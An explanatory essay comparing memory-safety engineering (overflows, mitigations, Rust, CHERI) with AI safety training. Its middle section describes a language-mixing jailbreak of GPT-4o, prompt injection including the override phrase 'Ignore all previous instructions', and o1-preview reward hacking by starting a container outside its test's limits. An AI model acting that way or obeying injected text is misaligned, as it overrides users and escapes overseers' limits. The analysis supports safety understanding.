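# What the shift from patching memory bugs to memory-safe languages suggests for AI safety

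## Memory bugs, AI alignment and the terms of the comparison

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use. Programs written in C and C++, including most operating systems and web browsers, often are not memory-safe, and attackers have exploited the resulting bugs since at least 1988. For decades software companies responded with patches, which each fix one known bug, and mitigations, which make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. More recently, companies and governments have turned to memory-safe languages such as Java, Go, Swift and Rust, which prevent these bugs by default.

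Some AI researchers think their field is still at the patching stage. They are concerned with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Developers now do much of this work by training a model to behave well, waiting until somebody finds an input that defeats the training, and then training it again. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) liken this routine to the long contest over memory bugs, and they predict that attackers will keep winning until developers design models for safety from the beginning. Yoshua Bengio, one of the four authors, has proposed such designs. If the comparison holds, some of the effort that now goes into repair should go into redesign. The most likely reason it would not hold is that AI has no counterpart to a memory-safe language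 for developers to switch to.

### How a memory bug works

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, each holding one byte, and the number of a cell is its address. To store data, such as a name that a user types, a program sets aside a run of neighbouring cells called a buffer. It tracks the buffer with a pointer, a variable that holds an address. An array is a buffer divided into elements of equal size. To find an element, a C program takes the address where the array starts and adds the element's number times its size. It does not check whether the result still lies inside the array.

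These few lines of C contain a common mistake:

```c
int array[100];
int target = 1;

for (int i = 0; i <= 100; i++)
    array[i] = 0;
```

C counts from zero, so the hundred elements are numbered 0 to 99. The programmer wanted to set them all to zero but typed `<=` instead of `<`, so the loop runs once too often and its last pass writes to element 100, which does not exist. Suppose the array starts at address 1000 and each integer takes four bytes. Element 99 then fills addresses 1396 to 1399, and element 100 would begin at 1000 + 100 × 4 = 1400. If the compiler, which turns the source text into machine instructions, has put `target` directly after the array, at address 1400, the last pass changes its value from 1 to 0, although `target` appears nowhere in the loop.

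The program may not show an error message. If `target` recorded whether a visitor still has to enter a password, the program would now let everybody in. A different compiler might lay out memory differently, and the same mistake might then crash the program or have no visible effect, because the C standard leaves the outcome undefined. This makes the bug easy to miss in testing. Programmers call it a buffer overflow, which is a write or read past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

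The stray value in this example is always zero, but an overflow is more dangerous when the data comes from outside the program. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the usual case, in which a programmer reserves a fixed space for a user's text and forgets to check the text's length. Text that is too long spills into adjacent memory, so whoever sent it controls what is written there. That memory may hold addresses that determine which instructions the processor runs next. An attacker who overwrites one of these addresses can divert the program to other instructions. Sometimes those instructions arrive in the same input, which is possible because modern computers keep instructions and data in the same memory.

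A hijacked program keeps whatever permissions it had. *Buffer Overflows*, by Cowan, Wagle and colleagues, explains that attackers therefore typically target programs with full administrative rights, because controlling such a program gives them control of the machine. Williams-King and colleagues compare the result to a stranger logging in to a server unnoticed and running any command.

### Bounds and lifetime

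Memory safety requires a program to stay within the bounds of each piece of memory and to use that piece only while it is allocated. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) calls these spatial and temporal memory safety.

Gaynor's *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering* illustrates bounds and lifetime errors with a to-do list. If a user asks to change the eleventh item on a ten-item list, the program should refuse, but without bounds checks it may alter whatever lies after the list in memory, which could be another user's list. If the user deletes the list and then asks for its first item, the program may look in memory it has already given back, which may now hold another user's list. Programmers call this a use-after-free. Reading the wrong memory can be as harmful as writing to it, since it may reveal one person's data to another.

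The rules are simple, but skilled programmers still break them. Microsoft's engineers gave two examples from the Edge browser. In one, the code correctly checked a position against the length of a string, then ran a step that could change the length, and then copied data using the old position. The bug was easy to patch by moving the check closer to the copy, but the engineers warned that a simple rearrangement of the code could bring it back. In the other, the browser took a pointer to a buffer, ran more JavaScript, and went on using the pointer even though the script could have released the buffer. Microsoft concluded that it is nearly impossible to prove that such an error will never recur in a program as complex as a browser, because somebody would have to know everything that can happen between the program obtaining a pointer and using it.

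### From the Anderson report to the 70% figure

Memory bugs are older than most of the software they now affect. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, described an operating system with a function that moved small amounts of data between the user's memory and the system's own. The function did not check the addresses properly, so a user could overwrite parts of the monitor (the program that controlled the machine), insert new code and "seize control of the machine". Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) treats this as the first report of a memory safety vulnerability. C and C++ later spread the fault, but it did not begin with C, which appeared only in 1972.

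Anderson wrote that so many people work on an operating system that somebody is almost certain to leave out an important check. He wanted hardware and software with the defences built in. The argument for changing the design is as old as the first description of the bug, but it had little effect for decades. Secrecy may be part of the reason. *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, credits many of the later defences to the open discussion of the technique by a writer called Aleph One, well after Anderson's report.

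The public learned what memory bugs could do on 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Within hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet’s first cyberattack*. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), an analysis of the worm, showed that one of its ways in was a buffer overflow in `fingerd`, a small service that provides information about a machine's users. The service read each request with `gets`, a standard C routine that copies input into a buffer without checking the buffer's size. The worm also used a debugging option in a mail program and guessed passwords, so memory safety alone would not have stopped it.

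The response set a pattern of patching individual bugs while leaving their cause in place. Programmers at Berkeley searched their system for `gets`, found two services that called it, and published a patch for `fingerd`. Spafford wrote that nobody need worry about those specific attacks any more. But he also observed that experienced C programmers knew `gets` and similar functions were dangerous and used them anyway, and that the forthcoming official standard for C would include them.

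Thirty years later, Matt Miller, an engineer in Microsoft's Security Response Center, sorted twelve years of the company's vulnerabilities by root cause and presented the result at a conference in 2019. He counted those that Microsoft had both patched and entered in the public catalogue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). About 70% were memory safety problems, as PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reported. That share had hardly changed in over a decade, despite code review, training and automated checking tools.

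The other well-known source is Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *Memory safety* covers 912 security bugs since 2015 that were rated high or critical and were present in the stable version that ordinary users run. Around 70% of them were memory bugs, and half of those were use-after-free bugs.

The two figures match, although Microsoft counted every vulnerability with a catalogue entry and Chromium counted only the serious ones. Both cover only the flaws that somebody found in very large bodies of C and C++ code, so neither is a share of all software faults. They also don't measure attacks, but a count of vulnerabilities used in attacks gives a similar share. Lord's *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cites a year in which Google's Project Zero team listed 58 vulnerabilities that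 attackers had used before the software's makers heard of them. Memory corruption accounted for 39 of these, or 67%.

The steady 70% share means only that memory bugs rose and fell in step with other vulnerabilities, not that decades of repair achieved nothing, as people often conclude. In Miller's data, the number of vulnerabilities grew every year, but the number that attackers turned into working exploits had fallen since 2010, which suggests that mitigations did protect users. The figure is better evidence that tools and training had no special success against memory bugs. Gavin Thomas, a manager in the same Microsoft team as Miller, drew that lesson in *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) and proposed moving developers to languages in which they could not introduce memory bugs.

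### How developers train a language model

The largest difference between the two fields is that nobody writes out a language model's behaviour line by line. A model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages, two of which matter most here.

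In pre-training, developers feed the network an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and have it repeatedly predict the next word. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

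Post-training shapes the model's behavior. Developers may give the model examples of good answers to imitate, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They may also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights to make better answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics or programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the result.

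Safety training belongs to this later stage. It teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended, for instance through examples of forbidden requests paired with suitable replies. Williams-King and colleagues regard it as a late addition to a system built for another purpose, and they argue that a model can act on far more inputs than any set of examples can cover. Their second criticism is stronger than their first. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can also work on safety earlier, by removing dangerous material from the text before pre-training starts. A model's helpfulness also comes largely from post-training, so lateness cannot be the only problem.

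Repair also works differently. When a C program overruns a buffer, a programmer can find the faulty line and change it without touching the rest. A model has no such line, so patching it means either training it further, which adjusts weights that serve many other purposes, or adding filters that block certain inputs and outputs.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and misbehaviour learned in training

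AI models fail in several ways that news reports tend to run together. It helps to ask who is causing the trouble.

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do what its safety training should prevent. In 2024, Williams-King and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which tools they would need to break into a car. The model refused in both English and Japanese, but when they asked in Japanese and requested an answer in English, it began listing tools. They suspect that the safety training included examples in each language but none that combined the two. If so, the model had learned to refuse certain kinds of text without learning the rule its developers intended.

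Prompt injection usually comes from a third party, and the user is the victim. Somebody hides text in an email, web page or other material that the model will read, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's mail, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The user's request is harmless, so training the model to refuse harmful requests from users does not address the problem.

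Prompt injection is also the failure that most resembles a memory bug. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one run of text, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. An overflow attack similarly gets a machine to treat an outsider's data as part of the program. Williams-King and colleagues make this their first analogy, though they also count users overriding the developer's instructions as prompt injection. Their example is the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", which worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) later found that prompt-injection attacks were succeeding less often as training methods improved.

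A model can learn to misbehave in training without any attacker. The best-known form is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1-preview model on a hacking exercise whose goal was to retrieve a secret text. The container (a sealed-off software environment) that should have run the exercise failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the service that managed such containers and used it to start the exercise, which went outside the limits of the test. Williams-King and colleagues call this a clear instance of reward hacking. Because it happened in a test and not during training, it is better described as a habit, learned in training, of reaching the goal by any available route.

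Memory bugs offer little guidance for this kind of failure. Even Williams-King and colleagues compare it instead to internet routing, where a network operator can announce false routes to draw in other people's traffic. The faulty loop broke a one-line rule to stay within elements 0 to 99, which a compiler or a running program can check without knowing what the software is for. A rule against reward hacking would have to specify what the developers actually wanted, and Williams-King and colleagues concede that human intentions are difficult to formalize.

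## Patches and mitigations for C programs, and what they cost

Companies with large amounts of C and C++ code spent decades defending it without changing the language. Google divided that work into three generations on its security blog in 2024: patching reported bugs, adding mitigations, and hunting for bugs before attackers find them. Companies still do all three. Patching requires emergency work from the software's maker and leaves users exposed until a fix arrives. Mitigations slow programs down, and bug hunting takes developers' time. These burdens continue because programmers keep adding C and C++ code, which brings new memory bugs.

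### Patching

A single patch can take little work. Microsoft fixed the Edge bug by moving one line of code. The work adds up because patches are needed so often. Google writes that software makers spend significant resources on frequent incidents and have to ship security updates constantly, though it gives no figure.

Relying on patches also leaves users open to attack. Until somebody reports a bug, no patch exists, and anyone who has found the bug privately can exploit it. After the report, users remain exposed until the update reaches their devices, and Google notes that attackers are exploiting known bugs faster and faster. Some devices never get the update. Aspinall, in *Secure Programming Lecture 5*, part of a University of Edinburgh course, mentions firmware (software built into a device) that nobody can upgrade. Such devices need protection that doesn't depend on repairing the faulty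 code, which is one reason to want mitigations.

### The steps of an attack

A memory bug is only the start of an attack, and a defence can step in later. The standard account of this is a survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), which breaks an attack into six steps:

1. The attacker makes a pointer invalid, either by pushing it out of bounds or by getting the program to release the memory it points to.
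2. The program reads or writes through the invalid pointer.
3. The write changes a stored address that determines which instructions run next.
4. The attacker's replacement address has to be the right one, so the attacker must know where things are in memory.
5. The program loads the replacement address and jumps to it.
6. The processor runs the instructions it finds there.

Szekeres and colleagues call this a control-flow hijack. Three other kinds of attack branch off at the third step. The attacker may overwrite the program's instructions, read out secret data, or change an ordinary variable, such as one that records whether a user is an administrator. Changing a variable in this way is called a data-only attack. The faulty loop in the previous section also changed a variable, `target`, but by accident.

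The model also contains a loop. The attacker may corrupt another pointer, and when the program uses that pointer, it causes a second memory error, which the attacker can aim more precisely than the first. Szekeres and colleagues argue that an attacker can in this way use any memory corruption bug to leak information, which threatens every defence that relies on a secret. Only full memory safety blocks all four kinds of attack, because it stops them in their first two steps.

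### Canaries, non-executable memory, randomisation and control-flow integrity

A stack canary protects the return address, the stored location where a program continues after the current function ends. The compiler places a secret value, the canary, between the function's buffers and the return address, and adds instructions that check the value just before the function returns. An overflow that runs from a buffer to the return address has to overwrite the canary, and the check then stops the program. Cowan and colleagues presented an early version, StackGuard, in 1998.

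The canary covers only that route. A faulty index can write directly to the return address without touching the canary, and a short overflow can change a neighbouring variable without reaching it. Aspinall also describes an arms race over the secret value. Attackers can look up a constant value, work out a predictable sequence of values, or use a second bug to copy an unpredictable value from memory.

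Non-executable memory blocks the last step of attacks that send in their own instructions as data. Processors can now label each page of memory (a fixed-size block) as writable or executable but not both, which prevents them from running anything that has just arrived as input. The x86 processors found in most PCs gained this feature between 2001 and 2004. The hardware does the checking, so the feature adds almost no overhead. Attackers responded by stringing together instructions already in the program, which the processor must be able to run. Browsers also need exceptions, because they translate JavaScript into machine instructions as it runs and must write those instructions to memory before running them.

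To reuse a program's own instructions, an attacker has to know their addresses. Address space layout randomisation therefore loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places. The PaX Team provided it for Linux in 2001. Some early versions chose among as few as 256 positions, so an attacker could try them all, at the risk of attracting attention. Newer systems have far more positions, but a single leaked address may reveal where the rest is. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits, catalogued in 2011 and 2012, that defeated both randomisation and non-executable memory by leaking addresses first. Five of the six used a scripting language such as JavaScript, which lets an attacker's web page or document do the necessary calculations on the victim's machine.

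Control-flow integrity, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2005, acts at the fifth step. Before the program jumps to an address it has read from memory, extra instructions check that address against a list of permitted destinations. Because the compiler makes the list before the program runs, the list permits too many destinations. If a function has a hundred callers, the check lets it return to any of them, although only one is correct at a given moment. The check also doesn't stop data-only attacks, because in those the program jumps only to permitted destinations.

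Szekeres and colleagues collected the slowdowns that the developers of these and other defences had reported:

| Defence | Average slowdown | Maximum slowdown | In use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Address randomisation | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation including the main program, on 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | No |
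| Control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No |
| Bounds checks on every pointer | 67% | 150% | No |
| Bounds and lifetime checks on every pointer | 116% | 300% | No |

The developers used different machines and test programs, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, every mitigation in use clearly added very little overhead.

### Why the stronger defences stayed unused

By 2010, researchers had achieved full memory safety for existing C programs, the bottom row of the table. Their tool SoftBound records the lowest and highest address each pointer may use, and its companion CETS records whether the memory is still allocated. The program checks both records before it uses a pointer. The developers proved formally that the combination catches every bounds and lifetime error, provided it covers the whole program. But programs took about 2.2 times as long to run on average,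 and four times as long in the worst case.

Szekeres and colleagues found that defences that slow programs by more than roughly 10% tend not to be widely adopted, and some people in industry put the limit at 5%. Most Linux distributors rejected even full address randomisation on 32-bit machines. They randomised only the shared libraries and left main programs at fixed addresses, which gave attackers a reliable supply of instructions to reuse.

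Compatibility was a problem as well as speed. A defence called Write Integrity Testing slowed programs by 10% on average and blocked most kinds of attack, but it never came into use, which Szekeres and colleagues attribute to poor compatibility. Programs depend on libraries that somebody else has compiled, so a protected program has to work with unprotected ones. If it passes a pointer to an unprotected library and the library moves the pointer, the record of the pointer's bounds becomes out of date, and the program may shut down although nothing is wrong. Companies don't want to ship products that crash during normal use. Defences that required programmers to annotate their source code also failed to come into use, because there was too much code to annotate.

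So companies chose defences mainly for their low overhead, and the ones they chose left the bugs in place and tried to stop the attack at a later step. Szekeres and colleagues wanted stronger protection, but they dismissed rewriting programs in safe languages and adding new features to processors as unrealistic, though companies have since tried both.

### Sanitizers and fuzzing

A slow check is less of a problem if it runs only during testing. AddressSanitizer, which Google engineers presented in 2012, builds checks into a test copy of a program. It keeps a map of valid memory and reports any access outside it. The checks slow the program by 73% on average. Valgrind, an older tool that works on programs without recompiling them, makes them about ten times slower.

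Such tools catch only errors that occur during the runs they monitor. Developers therefore combine them with fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to trigger a fault. Even then, AddressSanitizer can miss a use-after-free if the program has already reused the freed memory for something else, because the map shows that memory as valid again.

Fuzzing mostly takes people's time. Somebody has to set it up, sort through the crashes and fix the bugs they reveal, and Google found that teams need constant pressure to do so. As a result, much code gets little fuzzing. Even thorough fuzzing can miss vulnerabilities, and researchers have found some in code that had already been fuzzed extensively. Google built many of these tools and credits all three generations with making products significantly stronger, but it says that the costs keep rising while the risk remains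 too high.

### Memory tagging in hardware

In 2019 Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published its Memory Tagging Extension, which gives every 16 bytes of memory a tag from 0 to 15. When a program requests memory, it receives a pointer with the matching tag, and the processor compares the two tags each time the program uses the pointer. In an example from *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025), a pointer with tag 4 runs past the end of its memory into a neighbouring block with tag 1, and the processor detects the mismatch. The same comparison can catch a use-after-free if the memory has received a new tag before the old pointer is used.

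If the tags are random, two blocks share a tag 1 time in 16, so the check catches an error about 94% of the time. Each 128 bits of data needs a 4-bit tag, so the tags take up roughly 3% of memory.

Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* that the effect on speed varies widely from chip to chip. On the same set of programs, the average slowdown was 2% on Apple's M5 and 3% on the AmpereOne server chip. On an older set, the average slowdown on the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8 phone was 56% in the strict mode, which stops a faulty access before it takes effect. One program ran 6.64 times slower, which Noh and colleagues traced to a design decision that made the core carry out memory writes one after another. That is a weakness of the core, not of tagging in general. A looser mode, which reports the error a little later, reduced the core's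 average slowdown to 8%. Apple's figure is well within the 10% that Szekeres and colleagues thought companies would tolerate.

Tagging also has gaps. All the data in one block shares a tag, so tagging doesn't catch an overflow from one field to another within the block. An attacker who learns the tags can also forge a pointer with a matching tag. CHERIoT's *I don't care about memory safety*, written by a developer of stricter hardware protection, objects to any guarantee that holds only "as long as no one guesses a 4-bit number".

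### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple has taken the hardware route furthest. In September 2025 it announced Memory Integrity Enforcement for the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, after about five years of work. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, its engineers judged Arm's original design too weak to use against real attackers. The looser mode gave an attacker time to act before the error was reported, and the processor did not check access to untagged memory. Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version, which appeared in 2022.

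The finished system has three parts. The allocators, the software that hands out memory, keep different types of data apart. The processor always checks tags in strict mode. Further measures keep the tags secret, including from attacks that infer them from tiny differences in timing, which researchers had used to defeat tagging on Google's Pixel phones. The allocators also deliberately give neighbouring blocks different tags, so an overflow into the next block causes a mismatch every time instead of 15 times in 16. The system protects the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 other processes. Apple says it devoted an extraordinary amount of chip area, processor speed and memory to this, but gives no numbers.

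Apple's own attack team tested the system by trying to rebuild exploit chains that had worked on earlier iPhones. Spyware uses these sequences of linked exploits to take over a phone. The team could not get any of the chains to work, even when it replaced the bugs that no longer helped with new ones. Some faults survive, such as overflows inside a single block, though Apple calls them extremely rare.

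Outsiders got past the protection within eight months. In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced an exploit that gave an ordinary user of an M5 Mac full control of the machine with the protection switched on. The exploit was a data-only attack that used two bugs. One of Calif's researchers had found them on 25 April with help from Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May.

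iPhones followed in the autumn. Researchers jailbroke one despite the new protection, which for a phone means removing the maker's restrictions on what it can run, and Apple responded with a software update, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. In November Calif showed a jailbroken iPhone 18 Pro running in Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who fear targeted spyware. The jailbreak appeared to survive an update to iOS 27.2, as MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) reported. Even the most advanced mitigation has not freed Apple from patching.

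### What mitigations cost attackers

It is fairer to judge mitigations by how much effort an attack now takes than by whether they can be bypassed. In 1988 the Morris worm needed only a single overflow in `fingerd` to get into a machine. The exploits that Szekeres and colleagues listed for 2011 and 2012 had to leak addresses and then assemble an attack from the program's existing instructions. The fall in exploited Microsoft vulnerabilities that Miller reported is also consistent with attacks having become harder.

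Exploit prices also support this. Apple says that the only system-level attacks it sees on iPhones come from mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments for use against a few chosen people, and that these exploit chains cost millions of dollars. Apple has an interest in saying so, but Noh and colleagues also value the best vulnerabilities in the millions. They explain why unreliable exploits hurt the sellers. A spyware company recovers its costs by using the same exploit many times. If tagging makes most attempts crash, the victims may notice, and the crash reports can lead the software's maker to the bug. The exploit then loses its value much sooner.

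The most direct evidence comes from Elcomsoft, which lost by the change because its tools for extracting data from phones for investigators rely on exploits. Elcomsoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* reports that an exploit that works on other devices with the same version of the operating system fails at the first step on a device with Memory Integrity Enforcement. The new protection is therefore the likely reason. iVerify, a mobile security company, similarly concludes that Apple's defences since 2018 have significantly affected attackers, and not just hobbyists who wanted to unlock their own phones.

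Even CHERIoT's critic of memory tagging accepts that mitigations greatly reduce the damage. If an attack needs three forged pointers, each with a 1 in 16 chance of working, and gets one attempt per device, it succeeds on one device in 4,096. CHERIoT estimates that the attacker would compromise five million machines instead of two billion, but two billion divided by 4,096 is about half a million, which makes the case for mitigations stronger.

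This kind of protection lasts only as long as attacks take a lot of work, and Calif's exploit suggests that AI is making them easier. Apple's defence took five years to build, and a small team with an AI model needed about a week to get past it on a Mac. The team included experts, and Calif says the model would have had difficulty getting around the new protection alone. Calif also expects AI systems to find more bugs powerful enough to be exploited despite such defences.

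## How memory-safe languages remove the bugs

A memory-safe language, unlike canaries or address randomisation, stops an attack in the first two of the six steps that Szekeres and colleagues described. The language either keeps pointers from becoming invalid or stops the program before it uses an invalid one. Java and Go enforce this mostly while the program runs. Rust enforces much of it beforehand, because its compiler rejects programs that might misuse memory.

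### Bounds checks and garbage collection

A language can keep a program within bounds by storing the length of each array and checking every index against it. If the faulty loop that wrote to element 100 of a hundred-element array had been written in Java, the check would raise an error on the last pass before anything was written, so the neighbouring variable would keep its value.

Programmers had such checks a decade before C existed. *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare's 1980 Turing Award lecture, describes a version of the language ALGOL 60 that he designed for Elliott Brothers, a British computer manufacturer, which delivered it in 1963. It checked every array index against both ends of the array. Years later the company offered customers a way to switch the checks off for speed. They all refused, because they knew how often index errors occurred in live use. Hoare was dismayed that language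 designers still had not learned this lesson in 1980. The customers' machines had so little memory that compact code was another of his design principles, so the time and memory the checks used cannot be the whole reason that C left them out.

Multics, an influential operating system of the same period, offers similar evidence. Its developers wrote most of it in PL/I, a language in which the programmer declares the maximum length of each string. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell, who had tested Multics's security for the US Air Force, found essentially no buffer overflows in its published history. They credited the hardware as well as the language, so the result can't be attributed to PL/I alone.

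Bounds checks don't stop a program from using memory after releasing it. In C, the programmer decides when to release memory and sometimes gets it wrong. Java and Go instead use a garbage collector, software that runs alongside the program and releases only the memory that the program can no longer reach through its pointers. The program therefore cannot have a pointer to released memory, so use-after-free bugs cannot occur. Java, which Sun Microsystems released in 1995, made this combination of bounds checks and garbage collection common in commercial programming.

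The garbage collector uses processor time and extra memory, and it restricts how programmers arrange their data. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust*, an introduction to the language by researchers who study its safety, gives the example of pointers into the middle of an array, which Java does not allow because they make garbage collection inefficient. A programmer who needs to point at single elements has to make each one a separate object, which slows the program.

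Go's protection can also fail when threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) share a variable. Go represents a stretch of an array by its address, length and capacity, and does not update the three in one step. If two threads store different stretches in the same variable, a third may read the address of one and the length of the other. It may then pass its bounds check while reading memory outside the array. CHERIoT's *CHERI Myths* uses this case to argue that even type-safe languages can let malicious code through.

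### Why C prevailed

By 1995 safe languages had been in use for three decades, yet programmers kept writing operating systems and browsers in C and C++. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* attributes this to programmers' desire to control how data is laid out byte by byte and when memory is released. Java takes away much of that control. C had also spread with Unix, and each new C library gave programmers another reason to use C.

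The runtimes that execute programs in memory-safe languages such as Java, JavaScript and Python are often written in C or C++, as *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) points out. This is one reason browsers have memory bugs even though the JavaScript they run is memory-safe. A malicious script can attack the C++ code that runs it.

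Researchers tried to combine safety with control. Cyclone and Vault, two safe relatives of C from the early 2000s, offered strong guarantees but never came into mainstream use. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this was because no automatic check can confirm the safety of every low-level programming trick, so these languages either forbade code that programmers wanted to write or asked them to supply proofs. Rust, which the browser maker Mozilla sponsored, applies simple automatic rules to most code and lets programmers mark exceptions to them.

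### Ownership and borrowing

In Rust, each piece of memory belongs to one variable, called its owner. When that variable goes out of scope, usually because the function containing it has ended, the program releases the memory. The compiler can work out in advance where this will happen and insert the instruction to release the memory, so Rust needs no garbage collector and programmers don't have to remember to do it themselves. If one function passes the data itself to another, ownership moves to the second function, and the compiler rejects any later use of the data by the first.

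Often a function needs data only briefly, and then it can borrow it. Borrowing creates a reference, a pointer whose use the compiler tracks. At any moment a program may have either a single reference through which it can change the data, or any number of references through which it can only read. These four lines break that rule:

```rust
let mut v = vec![10, 11];
let second = &mut v[1];
v.push(12);
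println!("{}", *second);
```

The first line creates a vector, which is an array that can grow. The second borrows the element holding 11, the third adds 12 to the end, and the fourth prints the borrowed element. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program. But if the vector's buffer is full, `push` moves the elements to a larger buffer and frees the old one. `second` still points to the old buffer, so the fourth line is a use-after-free.

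Rust's compiler rejects the third line with the error "cannot borrow `v` as mutable more than once at a time". The variable `second` holds a mutable borrow, meaning one that permits changes, and that borrow must last until the fourth line because `second` is used there. `push` also changes the vector, so it needs its own mutable borrow while the first is still active. Without the fourth line, the first borrow would end before the call to `push`, and the program would compile.

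The compiler rejects the program because the buffer could be full, without checking whether it actually is. It therefore also rejects some programs that would have run correctly. Programmers have to rearrange that code, which is part of the extra work Rust's safety requires.

The released-buffer bug in Microsoft's Edge browser followed the same pattern. A Rust compiler can rule out such bugs by checking one function at a time, because each function's declaration specifies what the function borrows and whether it may change the borrowed data. The compiler doesn't have to trace everything a program might do between borrowing data and last using it.

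The borrowing rule also prevents data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them changes it. Java and Go allow data races. Rust checks array bounds while the program runs, much as Elliott's ALGOL did, because a compiler usually cannot tell in advance what value an index will have. If an index is out of range, Rust stops the program.

Rust mainly changed what programmers had to give up to prevent lifetime errors. They no longer needed a garbage collector, so they could have the control that had kept them using C.

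### Unsafe code

Some necessary code does not fit the ownership rules. In a doubly linked list, the neighbours on both sides of an item point to it, so a program that inserts or removes items has to change data that several pointers share. The vector in the example also needs an exception because, for speed, it sets aside more memory than it has filled and keeps its own record of which part contains data. The compiler cannot check that this record is correct.

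Other code operates below the level at which memory safety is defined. A memory allocator decides what counts as a separate piece of memory, and parts of an operating system's kernel have to access the memory of users' programs. CHERIoT says that programmers can make such code safer but can't make it completely safe.

For these cases Rust has the keyword `unsafe`. Inside an `unsafe` block, programmers can use C-style pointers, but they, not the compiler, are responsible for keeping the code memory-safe. They are expected to enclose the block in a library that stays memory-safe however safe code calls its functions. For example, someone who uses a vector never handles the raw pointers inside it. If memory is corrupted anyway, programmers can start by checking the `unsafe` blocks, whereas in C almost any line with a pointer could be the cause.

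Rust's designers could have built vectors into the language, as Python's designers did with lists, but that would only have hidden the unsafe code in the language's implementation. Python's lists, for example, are written in C.

Rust programs can still have memory-safety bugs. CHERIoT cites an automated search of public Rust packages that found 264 of them, most of them hard to notice without knowing the exact mistake to look for. The cve-rs project exploits a flaw in the compiler's borrowing checks to produce memory errors without using `unsafe`.

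The 264 isn't comparable with bug counts for C, though, because Rust developers treat a library as faulty if safe code could cause a memory error by calling it, whether or not any real program does. By that standard, according to without.boats' *What constitutes a vulnerability?*, the number of vulnerabilities in C would be "practically infinite".

### What the RustBelt proof establishes

Unsafe blocks make it unclear whether the language as a whole can be called safe. The usual proofs of language safety assume that every part of a program obeys the compiler's rules, and unsafe blocks exist for code that doesn't. Jung and colleagues instead defined safety by how code behaves. Under their definition, a program that contains a crashing branch but never takes it is safe, even if no automatic rule would accept it.

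Jung and colleagues gave each library a contract, which states what the library may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its results. Their argument then has three parts:

1. Code that passes the checks of safe Rust always fulfils its contract.
2. A library with unsafe code inside needs a separate proof that it fulfils its contract.
3. A complete program whose parts all fulfil their contracts never does anything undefined, which rules out memory errors.

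So a program is safe if all its unsafe code sits in libraries that somebody has proved correct in this sense. Jung and colleagues proved the first and third parts once and for all, and the second for at least ten library components. These included `Mutex`, a lock that lets threads take turns changing data, and `Arc`, which lets threads share data and releases it when the last one has finished. The program Coq checked every step of the proofs.

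These results apply to a simplified model of Rust, not the compiler that people use. The model omits traits, a large part of the language that has caused subtle safety bugs. The ten components were also rewritten for the model. Still, the model was realistic enough that building it exposed a previously unknown safety bug in Rust. RustBelt gives the exact statement that must be proved to show that a new library is safe, but in 2021 *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* still described such proofs as work for people with a deep background in the field.

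### CHERI, Fil-C and formal verification

Rust helps most with new code. Watson and colleagues estimate that there are several billion lines of existing C and C++ code, and cite an industry estimate that rewriting one billion lines would cost around $1 trillion. CHERI and Fil-C are attempts to make that code safe with few changes.

CHERI is a processor design that replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. A program can narrow these limits but never widen them, and the processor blocks any access that exceeds them. Unlike memory tagging, this check does not depend on chance or on a secret that an attacker could learn. It also happens before any data has leaked or changed.

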